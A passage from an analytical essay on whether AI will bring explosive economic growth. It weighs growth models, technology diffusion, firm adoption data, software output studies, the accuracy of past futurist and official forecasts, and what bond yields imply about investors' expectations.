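Both simulations also depend on whether people will always have to do some tasks. Jones and Tonetti give the examples of helping a patient with dementia through the night, running a kindergarten class and rewiring an old building. If people keep 3% of tasks forever, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which the model sets at 0.5% a year. If machines can take over every task, growth explodes. In the private-business simulation, the two paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so someone who finds that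 simulation convincing can forecast growth to 2050 without settling the question. In the computer-industry simulation, the answer determines whether income becomes infinite by 2060.

The paper is preliminary, and its results have changed between versions. Jones's slides from February 2026 put incomes in 2060 at 19% above trend, compared with 13% in the March version of the paper and about 15% in the May slides. These changes are small for a forecast this long, but growth in the fast simulation reaches 13% by about 2040 in the May slides, up from nearly 10% in March.

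### Whether AI would remove the bottlenecks

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) finds the paper a reasonable account of the past but doubts it will change many optimists' minds. He argues that its building blocks would have been familiar ten years ago, and that it leaves out several ways AI could differ from earlier machines.

In the model, research improves all tasks in fixed proportions, but Coey expects companies to direct research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are largest. The weak-link theory itself supports this objection, since scarce tasks earn high returns. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes a model in which capital flows towards tasks with little data when tasks are hard to substitute, and automation keeps rising. However, companies had the same incentive throughout the twentieth century, and the historical automation rate of 1.7%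 a year already includes the effect of their efforts. People still do the tasks that those efforts failed to automate. Directed research would change the forecast only if AI made it more successful than it was in the past.

Coey also suggests treating AI as a new kind of worker. The model has only people, who improve slowly, and machines, which take over one task after another. Digital workers could multiply as fast as companies buy chips, which would ease the labour shortage directly. If they could do every task, the weak links would be gone, and the economy would be close to the one in which Erdil and Besiroglu find explosive growth. But workers without bodies can do only cognitive tasks. By the earlier formula, even an unlimited supply of them would add between 19% and 238%, depending on *σ*, unless the freed workers moved into other jobs or the AI invented better robots.

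The blog Bayesian Investor disagrees mainly about robots. It forecasts that general-purpose robots will match a typical worker around the end of this decade, and that growth will reach at least 30% by 2040. Once robots can do the remaining human tasks, it argues, *σ* between those tasks and the rest hardly matters, because something other than labour, such as energy, then limits output. This conclusion follows if the robots arrive on time, but the evidence for that is weaker, since the blog extends METR's trend from computer tasks to physical ones. Self-driving cars are a discouraging precedent. Jones points out that they are still spreading gradually more than twenty years after they succeeded in a 2005 race organised by DARPA, the American military's research agency.

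AI may also change numbers that the model treats as fixed. If it helps scientists find and combine earlier work, *φ* in the idea production function rises, and if it helps them choose better experiments, *λ* rises. Raising *φ* from −2 to −1 would increase *r* from one third to one half and the feedback in the private-business simulation from 0.95 to about 1.4, enough for an explosion. Coey acknowledges that the evidence for such changes is still anecdotal. Stronger feedback also doesn't necessarily bring an early explosion, since the one in the computer-industry simulation takes forty years.

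Two further objections concern the model's structure. First, it has a single stock of ideas, so AI research can't speed up AI separately from everything else. Davidson and colleagues' model has several research sectors, so it allows this, and it can produce a singularity despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Second, the model assumes that either a person or a machine does each task. In practice, AI often helps a person do a task faster. If it helps nurses and electricians as well as programmers, even the weak links will improve. Coey concedes that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

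### How long new technologies take to spread

AI can only take over a task once somebody puts it to use. Thomas Edison was experimenting with electric light in the 1870s, and it took about fifty years for electricity to transform factories and cities. Steam-powered factories ran their machines from one central shaft. Electric motors could go anywhere on the floor, but owners had to rearrange the building to benefit, as Jones explained in a talk that survival8 (2026) wrote up. Computers needed spreadsheets, databases and new ways of working before they did much for productivity. In 1987 Robert Solow remarked on how little the spread of computers showed in the productivity statistics.

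American incomes grew at a steady 2% a year even as great inventions spread. This might suggest that such inventions don't accelerate growth, but Jones raises the possibility that growth would have slowed without them. In that case, AI might be the next invention that keeps growth at 2%.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known case for slow diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They treat inventing better AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products as separate stages. Inventions can come quickly, but adoption depends on how fast people learn new habits, firms reorganise and governments change their rules. In areas where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine, they expect safety requirements to slow adoption further. They accept that AI could eventually matter as much as electricity, but think the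 change will take decades.

AI may spread faster than electricity did. A factory owner in 1900 had to buy motors and rebuild, while a firm today can start using a new AI model within minutes on computers it already owns. Aschenbrenner argues that AI able to work like a remote employee would be easier to adopt than today's chatbots, because firms wouldn't have to redesign their work around it. New companies organised around AI could also take business from slower rivals. But firms will still need licences, safety tests and customers' trust, so adoption will probably be much faster in software and advertising than in hospitals and construction.

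### AI use by American firms

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they use AI. The share that do rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey ending on 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. That is about 8 percentage points a year. At that pace, half of all firms would use AI by late 2029, which is much faster than electricity spread.

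AI use is more common at large firms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, charts the October data and finds AI in use at 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees and at 33.5% of those with 100 to 249. These figures can't be compared with those from before November 2025, when the Bureau broadened its question from AI used to produce goods or services to AI used in any business function. A chart that joined the two series would show a jump in adoption caused mostly by the change in wording.

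The Census counts a firm as a user whether it has rebuilt its business around AI or has one employee drafting emails with it. In a Goldman Sachs survey from August 2026, 86% of 2,473 small-business owners who had attended the bank's training programme used AI, up from 56% in 2024. But only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), and 84% said it hadn't changed the size of their workforce. Owners who have attended such a programme aren't typical, which probably explains much of the difference from the Census figure. Even in this group, only about 15% of firms have reorganised around AI in the way that electricity eventually required.

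Firms are adopting AI far faster than they adopted earlier technologies, as optimists expected, but most adopters still use it for fairly limited purposes, as Narayanan and Kapoor expected.

### More code, but few more releases

The best direct test of weak links so far comes from software, where adoption is most advanced. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They identified new users of each AI tool from Microsoft's records and compared each one with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

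The study covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, which completes code as the developer types; interactive agents, which write and edit code alongside the developer; and autonomous agents, which work alone until they finish a task. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. The table shows the combined effect of all three on output, from individual lines of code to finished software.

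| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at every stage, because people still have to review the changes, combine them and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate a *σ* of 0.25 between AI output and the human work that follows, close to Jones and Tonetti's 0.3. As a rough guide, if coding made up half the cost of finished software, the earlier formula implies that even free and unlimited coding would raise releases by only 26%. Near that limit, better coding tools would add very little, and further gains would have to come from AI that also reviews and releases software.

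Demand looks even weaker. The number of new apps in four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, has broadly risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. A growing share of new apps fail to find even a modest audience. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether this is because many of the additional apps are poor or because people need time to discover them.

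The study isn't a randomised experiment, and developers may adopt a tool just when they are about to get busier. The researchers checked for this by matching users on past activity and running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. Counting releases ignores their size, so a release with twice as many features still counts as one. The data leave out software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit may be. Some projects built with the newest agents may also not have been released yet. The drop from 180% to 30% is good evidence of bottlenecks in public software today, but weaker evidence that they will last.

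### What explosive growth would require

The growth AI adds depends on the size of the gain and the speed of adoption. If AI multiplies output by *G* over *T* years, it adds roughly *G*^(1/*T*) − 1 to growth in each of those years. The table shows this added growth in percentage points a year, using the gains for a *σ* of 0.3.

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | Total gain | Over 5 years | Over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 50 years |
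|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work (one third) | 1.19 times | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 90% of the economy | 2.7 times | 22 | 10 | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| 95% of the economy | 3.6 times | 29 | 14 | 6.6 | 2.6 |
| 99% of the economy | 7.2 times | 48 | 22 | 10 | 4.0 |

If AI spread as slowly as electricity, even perfect automation of 99% of the economy would add only 4 percentage points to annual growth. Growth of 30% would require AI to take over about 95% of the economy within five years, or 99% within seven and a half, and it would end once the transition was complete. Growth would be faster and could last longer if freed workers moved to the remaining tasks, or if higher output paid for research that automated those tasks too. But real machines have costs and limits, so their gains would be smaller than those from infinite productivity. At a *σ* of 0.5, automating 75% of the economy within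 five years would produce growth of about 30%. Much of this dispute therefore depends on the value of *σ*, which economists have measured only for earlier technologies.

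## What the track records of past forecasts show

No economy has experienced AI-driven explosive growth, so nobody can test a model of it directly. The next best evidence is how accurate past forecasts of new technology and economic growth have been.

### How to score a forecast

Scorers need a forecast with a clear event and a date, like the singularity forecast rewritten in stages earlier. If the forecaster also gives a probability, the usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

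Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event 80% scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone isn't enough, because a forecaster who knows nothing about the individual questions can be perfectly calibrated by giving them all the same average probability.

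A forecaster's score also needs a comparison, such as a forecast that nothing will change or that the present trend will continue. According to Luu's *Futurist predictions*, the economist Bryan Caplan reports that he has won all 23 of his public bets. Caplan waits for people to make extreme claims and then bets against them, once at odds of 1 to 100. His judgement is clearly good, but with this method he would never predict a big change until it was almost certain.

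When events are rare, it takes many forecasts to tell good forecasters from bad ones. Suppose a forecaster answers 100 questions about events that each have a 5% chance of happening. Her expected Brier score is 0.0475 if she says 5% every time and 0.05 if she says 0% every time. Someone who dismisses every singularity prediction can therefore have nearly as good a record as someone who gives each one the right odds.

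Finally, the scorer has to collect all of a person's predictions, including the forgotten ones. Luu points out that a futurist who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% of them right still has 20 successes to advertise.

### Futurists and their dates

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive for *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). More than a third of the forecasters put it 15 to 25 years after the time of writing, and the predictions that had already failed looked much like the newer ones. The paper also reported that experts' predictions were no different from anybody else's, but AI Impacts later traced that result to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The habit of choosing a date about twenty years away, whatever the current year, is a good reason to distrust such dates, although one of them will eventually be right if human-level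 AI is possible. Kurzweil's singularity date of 2045 doesn't follow this pattern, since it was forty years away when he named it and is now nineteen years away.

Forecasts of technology in general have a somewhat better record. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Shannon Fye, Carie Mullins and colleagues found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasters were as likely to put an event too late as too early, so no single correction works for every date.

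Forecasts about computers did better than others in that study. Richard Albright found the same in 2002, when he asked experts to assess a hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had expected by 2000. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were right, but fewer than half of those in other fields were. This is mildly encouraging for forecasts of when AI will reach given capabilities, but less so for forecasts of explosive growth, which also depends on robots, energy and construction.

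Mullins later did a study for Open Philanthropy of forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser reviewed that study and others, also for Open Philanthropy, and concluded that it was hard to learn much from any of them. Most of the old forecasts were too vague to check, gave no probabilities, and had no baseline for comparison.

#### Why Karnofsky and Luu disagree

For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems Fine*, Karnofsky (2022) asked the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb searched 475 files covering about a third of their non-fiction. Most of the predictions looked at least thirty years ahead. Asimov and Clarke got about half of theirs right, and Heinlein about 35%. Karnofsky considers this mediocre but far from hopeless, especially as the writers put little effort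 into their predictions and Asimov's were often detailed and not at all obvious.

Dan Luu checked the predictions of people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, where those predictions were old enough to judge. Of the futurists he could score, Patrick Dixon did best, with 10% of his predictions right, and the physicist Michio Kaku got 3%. According to *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, Luu thinks the overall record is quite bad and counts it as evidence against today's long-range forecasts too.

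Karnofsky and Luu graded different people by different standards, so their percentages can't be compared directly. Luu mostly holds predictions to what the futurist wrote. By that standard he gives the programmer Steve Yegge 50%, but the score would be about 80–90% if near misses counted. The two may differ most in the questions they asked. Karnofsky asked whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about the distant future, and a success rate of one half on hard questions is enough to show that they can. Luu asked which methods of prediction deserve trust, and found that most futurists apply one or two big ideas to every subject without knowing much about those subjects. Both conclusions seem reasonable to me, but neither supports relying on a particular year.

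#### Kurzweil's score

The same problem is easy to see with one man's record.

| Scorer | Predictions | Share judged right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 made since the 1990s | 86% |
| Volunteers organised by Armstrong, 2013 | 172 made in 1999 about 2009 | About 42% |
| Volunteers organised by Armstrong, 2020 | 105 made in 1999 about 2019 | About 24% |
| Luu | A list on Wikipedia | 7% |

Kurzweil's own figure is the least trustworthy, since he decided what counted as a success. Luu's 7% comes from a different, shorter list, so it doesn't show that Kurzweil exaggerated his accuracy twelvefold. Armstrong's projects are the fairest test, because several people graded predictions from a single book. They also show how accuracy fell as the horizon grew from ten years to twenty.

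Most of Kurzweil's errors were in the same direction, with changes coming later than he expected or not at all. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within a decade it would rise by more than a year every year. Luu finds that the actual rise was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date for passing the one-year mark to 2029, eighteen years later than he first predicted. *Futurism's Track Record* describes a similar pattern among past futurists, who were often right about what would become possible, but expected it too early and were poor at predicting the social consequences. This is an impression from wide reading rather than a count.

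Experts can retain some forecasting skill over long periods. Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years (*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, 2023). Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes in national borders. Tetlock's team deliberately chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success, whereas a singularity would involve extremely rapid change.

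### Official growth forecasts

Mainstream economic forecasts have a longer and much cleaner record. CBO (2023) compared its own forecasts since the late 1970s with those of successive administrations and with the Blue Chip consensus, an average of about fifty private forecasts. The table gives the errors for real output growth in percentage points a year. A positive average error means the forecasts were too high on average.

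| | CBO | Administration | Blue Chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, two years ahead | About 0 | 0.3 | About 0 |
| Root mean square error, two years ahead | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Average error, five years ahead | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Root mean square error, five years ahead | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The root mean square error is the square root of the average squared error, so it gives large misses extra weight. An error of 1.1 points a year leaves the economy about 5.6% larger or smaller than expected after five years, which is a big miss for a forecast of about 2% growth. But CBO's errors in the two directions nearly cancel, so readers don't need to correct its forecasts for a tendency to underestimate growth. Administrations have been too optimistic by half a point over five years, which is a reason for caution when the White House projects 3%.

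CBO lists changes in the trend of labour productivity among the main causes of its errors. American productivity growth slowed in the early 1970s, sped up in the mid-1990s and slowed again in the mid-2000s, and each time forecasters kept expecting the old rate for several years. In 1996, for example, CBO expected the economy to grow by about 2% a year over the next five years, and it grew by more than 4%. This is probably the closest the record comes to testing how official forecasters cope with a new technology, since computers were a large part of the boom. They missed the boom, but the error was about two percentage points a year, and the faster productivity growth lasted only about a decade.

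The record is also shorter than the number of forecasts suggests, because CBO's five-year forecasts from 1979 to 2018 overlap. The years they cover contain only about nine separate five-year periods, which is enough to show how large ordinary errors are but not how accurate CBO would be in an economy unlike any of those nine. CBO (2025) has since updated the comparison and added the Survey of Professional Forecasters, but two more years of data make little difference to this limit.

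### Solar power and simple trends

Official forecasters have done much worse with solar power. For years, the International Energy Agency published scenarios in which annual solar installations stayed roughly flat, but actual installations kept growing rapidly. The agency's main scenarios are conditional on governments sticking to their stated policies, much as CBO's baseline is conditional on current law. That explains some of the error but not why it recurred for so long.

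Cost forecasts had the same fault. Rupert Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020 for *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022). The projections averaged 2.6% a year, and all were below 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, that is a drop of 80%, compared with 23% at the average projected rate. Many of the models had built-in limits on how cheap solar power could get or how fast it could spread.

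A forecaster who had just extended the past trend would have done better. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Béla Nagy and colleagues tested several rules for extending cost trends on 62 technologies. For various past dates, they fitted each rule to the data available at the time and compared its forecasts with what followed. The best rule was Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, was nearly as good, because production usually grows exponentially, which makes the two rules' forecasts almost the same.

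J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond worked out how quickly such forecasts go wrong in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), using 53 technologies. They treat the logarithm of cost as a steady trend plus random yearly shocks. In the simplest version, with *m* years of data and a forecast *τ* years ahead, the typical error in the logarithm is

*K* × √(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

where *K* is the size of a typical yearly shock. The term *τ* comes from future shocks, and *τ*²/*m* comes from not knowing the true trend. The table uses a *K* of 0.15 and twenty years of data.

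| Years ahead | Typical error, as a factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 2.6 |
| 30 | 3.7 |

When a forecast looks further ahead than its data go back, uncertainty about the trend causes most of the error. METR's data on AI task lengths start in 2019, so forecasts based on them reach that point in about 2033. The formula also assumes that the trend won't change, so its error estimates are a minimum.

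These studies support extending a long trend in cost or performance for about a decade, as long as the forecast's range widens with time. They probably overstate the method's accuracy a little, because people keep good data on technologies that succeed. None of the 62 cost curves includes data on GDP.

### AI forecasts that have resolved

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 experts and superforecasters 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 questions with known answers. The table gives the probabilities that the experts and the superforecasters had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

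| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no question, the Brier scores are about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Both are far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. But the four bad misses are closer to one independent miss, because they all came from surprise at how fast language models improved after 2022.

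The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.60 million for experts and 0.32 million for superforecasters. So they didn't always underestimate new technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than an algorithm that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but still didn't beat extending the trend.

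The most accurate forecasters don't agree about the long run. The institute found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, so the tournament results don't show whose singularity date to trust. A better test will come in 2030, when a question resolves on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The main question in the institute's newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, on whether progress will be slow, moderate or rapid, also resolves in 2030.

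Errors in individual assumptions can matter as much as errors in dates. According to a retrospective quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra's 2020 model was close on the price of computing and on how much companies would spend. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and the real figure in the retrospective is 200%. That is 1.6 doublings a year instead of 0.4. Her other two trends together contributed about 0.9 doublings a year, so total growth was almost twice as fast as in her model.

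#### Forecasts that were too fast

More recent forecasters have sometimes overshot. In a survey about AI progress in 2025, respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Epoch AI adds that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to make more aggressive forecasts, but it doesn't think forecasters as a group should change their views much.

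Faulty tests in the benchmark may partly explain the gap. In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models most often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly might therefore score only about 84%, below what the respondents had forecast.

Bold claims by individuals did worse. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and another forecast gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. *2025 in AI predictions* marks Musk's prediction as mostly false and the other as false.

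#### AI 2027

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to score because it contains many numerical predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), a self-assessment from early 2026, estimated that progress in 2025 was roughly 65% as fast as predicted.

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
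| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |

The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Counting each kind of measure once gives 58–66%, while averaging the individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The AI Futures Project prefers the lower figures because seven of the fifteen individual predictions concern computing power, which it considers less informative.

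In August 2026 the project graded the scenario again, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a range of 70–90%, with 75% as a working figure. The rise from 65% to 75% doesn't show that progress sped up, because the graders had dropped the oldest predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where progress had lagged far behind the scenario. The project is also grading its own predictions, although it publishes the details.

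The two grades imply dates for superintelligence about six months apart. *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025 and had superintelligence arriving by the end of 2027, 32 months later. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would take 49 months and arrive around May 2029. At 75%, it would take 43 months and arrive around November 2028. These dates assume a constant pace, but in its first grading the project expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future.

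The scenario has done better on technology than on politics. According to its update, most of the predictions in the mid-2026 chapter were wrong. China hasn't merged its AI companies into one national project, and the leading American laboratories aren't as secure as predicted. The largest error was in how much the public would care about AI. Kokotajlo's earlier essay *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) has a similar record. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises it highly but lists AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy and American limits on chip exports among its misses. Both came at least a year and a half sooner than he predicted. The AI propaganda he expected largely did not appear. The praise comes from a co-author of *AI 2027*. Many people also wrote about the future of AI in 2021, so at least one of their essays was likely to look good by now.

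### Whether the errors carry over to output

The record so far gives little support to the idea that economists must be underestimating growth because experts underestimated AI. In February 2023, shortly before GPT-4 came out, CBO forecast that the American economy would grow by an average of 1.9% a year over five years. Growth was about 2.9% in 2023, 2.8% in 2024 and a little above 2% in 2025. Average growth was therefore roughly 0.7 points above the forecast, but well inside the range of 0.6% to 3.1% to which CBO had given a two-thirds chance. The studies of recent productivity described earlier mostly attribute the improvement to causes other than AI. Over the same three years, AI reached results that superforecasters had thought about 10% likely.

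Solar power is an example over a longer period. It beat official forecasts for some twenty years, while world output kept growing at about 3%. Computers are the best counterexample, since the boom of the late 1990s did surprise CBO.

The futurists who forecast economic output directly greatly overestimated it. Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) described an economy that doubled every 15 years (4.7% growth a year), and Luu reads it as strongly implying that this pace would last at least another 70 years. Growth in rich countries slowed within a few years of publication. Kurzweil expected the growth rate itself to keep rising exponentially, but it hasn't.

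AI revenue has grown faster than most people expected, which might be an early sign of larger effects. Respondents to the 2025 survey underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. According to a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, apparently by one of the *AI 2027* graders, revenue has since moved further ahead of that scenario too. Aschenbrenner's predictions were bolder, and *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) found revenue well behind his sketch of about $100 billion a year. That was in the spring, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $20 billion. Reuters reported in August that it had passed $65 billion, so revenue may soon catch up with his figure.

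Even so, OpenAI's $20 billion in 2025 was less than 0.1% of American GDP, so forecasters could be wrong about it by a factor of two, or even five, with no noticeable effect on the national accounts. The past few years therefore show that unexpected progress in AI capability doesn't always lead to unexpected growth, but they are weak evidence about a time when AI revenue is a sizeable share of the economy. They give a reader some reason to expect AI milestones sooner than the typical expert did in 2022, but no comparable reason to add a percentage point to CBO's growth forecast.

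### What five quiet decades show

People have talked about an approaching singularity since at least the 1960s, and growth in rich countries has been unremarkable ever since. How much this counts against the idea depends on the specific claim. Suppose the claim is that explosive growth has a 10% chance of starting in any decade. The probability of five decades without it is then 0.9⁵, or 0.59. On the rival view that explosive growth can't happen, that probability is 1. Someone who initially gave the two views equal odds should now give the first one a probability of 0.59/1.59, or 37%.

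| Claimed chance per decade | Probability of five quiet decades | Belief in the claim, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 | 49% |
| 10% | 0.59 | 37% |
| 30% | 0.17 | 14% |
| 50% | 0.03 | 3% |

Fifty years without a singularity nearly rule out the claim that one had a 50% chance of happening each decade, but they barely count against the claim that the chance was 10%. It would take about 28 decades without one to lower belief in the 10% claim from 50% to 5%. Forecasts with a fixed date, such as von Foerster's for November 2026, are much easier to refute.

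The calculation assumes the same chance in every decade, and hardly anyone who expects explosive growth from AI believes that. If such growth requires machines that can do most research, its chance was close to zero in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s, however high it may be in the 2030s. Both sides would then have predicted the lack of explosive growth in those decades equally well, so the 50% should not change.

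## Checking a forecast against interest rates and economic statistics

If explosive growth were likely within twenty years, there should already be some signs of it in public data. People who expected it would save less and borrow more, which would raise interest rates today. If the change had already begun, productivity would be growing faster and income would be shifting from workers to the owners of machines.

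### Why expected riches raise interest rates

Someone who earns $50,000 a year and is sure of earning $500,000 in ten years has little reason to save. An extra dollar is worth more to her now than it will be then, so she would rather borrow. If most people feel this way, the demand for loans exceeds the supply, and interest rates rise until the two balance. People who expect to die soon also save less, because they may never get to spend the money. Interest rates therefore rise when people expect either great wealth or extinction.

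Economists usually express this with the Ramsey rule:

*r* = *ρ* + *θg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the growth of consumption per person. The term *ρ* measures impatience and includes the yearly chance of extinction. The term *θ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. When *θ* is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to her.

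With *ρ* at 1% and *θ* at 1, an increase in growth from 1.5% to 10% raises the real interest rate by 8.5 points, from 2.5% to 11%. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) use the same values and get a real rate of 31% when growth is 30%, far above any in advanced economies today. A 3% yearly risk of extinction would add about 3 points to the real rate.

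These figures assume that everyone is certain of the event and that it starts at once. If investors instead see a 10% chance of growth jumping to 10% in ten years' time, a thirty-year bond would cover twenty years of possible fast growth. In the boom, people would be so rich that the bond's payment would be worth just 18% of its value in an ordinary future. Its price today would therefore fall to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.18, or about 92% of what it would otherwise be. Spread over thirty years, that 8% loss adds less than 0.3 points to the yearly yield. Simple averaging gives 0.1 × (20/30) × 8.5, or about 0.6 points, which is twice the true effect.

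The table shows how many points different beliefs would add to the yield of a thirty-year real bond that pays everything at the end, with *θ* set to 1.

| Chance of the event | 10% growth starts in 5 years | In 10 years | In 20 years | Unlimited wealth or extinction within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 20% | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 1.93 | 1.75 | 1.12 | 2.31 |
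| 100% | 7.08 | 5.67 | 2.83 | No limit |

A 10% chance of even the most extreme singularity can't add more than 0.35 percentage points to the bond's yield, because the bond's price depends mostly on ordinary futures, in which people still need the money. We can therefore infer from long real yields that investors don't consider a singularity likely, but not whether they give it a 10% chance or none.

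Share prices are even harder to interpret. Chow and colleagues point out that fast growth would raise future profits but also the interest rate at which investors discount them, so share prices could rise or fall. Extinction would make shares worthless, and a private company or a government might end up with most of the profits.

### Whether real rates follow growth in practice

Earlier studies had found only a weak link between growth and real interest rates, or a negative one. Most used short-term rates, or estimated expected inflation from past inflation. Chow and colleagues instead used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, and professional forecasters' expectations for up to 89 countries. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecasts by one point, ten-year real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, with an average of 0.53. If *θ* is 0.53, the 8.5 points above fall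 to 4.5.

The direction of the effect is consistent, but expected growth never explained more than about a tenth of the changes in real rates. To limit the influence of outliers, the researchers also removed cases in which expected growth moved by more than half a point between two surveys. Applying their results to a jump of 8.5 points therefore means extrapolating far beyond the changes they studied. The evidence on mortality comes from individuals, such as people in Malawi who saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. Savers may respond differently to a danger that threatens everyone.

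Thirty-year inflation-linked US government bonds yielded about 2.5% in 2025, which is what the rule predicts for ordinary growth of 1.5%. If investors had seen a 50% chance of 10% growth from the mid-2030s, the yield should have been about 4.3%. A 10% chance of such growth would imply a yield of 2.8%. Since nobody knows *ρ* or *θ* precisely, that is close enough to the actual yield that investors may have expected this.

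The three economists' earlier essay, *AGI and the EMH* (2023), drew a stronger conclusion from low real rates over thirty to fifty years. (EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, that prices reflect all available information.) It argued that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating it. The table suggests a third possibility, that investors give transformative AI a modest probability that can't be detected in bond yields.

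### Bond yields around AI news

Real rates have risen since 2020, perhaps because investors have started to expect faster growth. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) tests this with four models that use bond prices to estimate the long-run real rate, *r*\*, which is the short-term real rate that investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed. The four estimates have risen by an average of 1.16 percentage points from their lows in 2020 and 2021. In the table, a rise that large would need a chance of well over 20%, so AI could in principle be an important cause.

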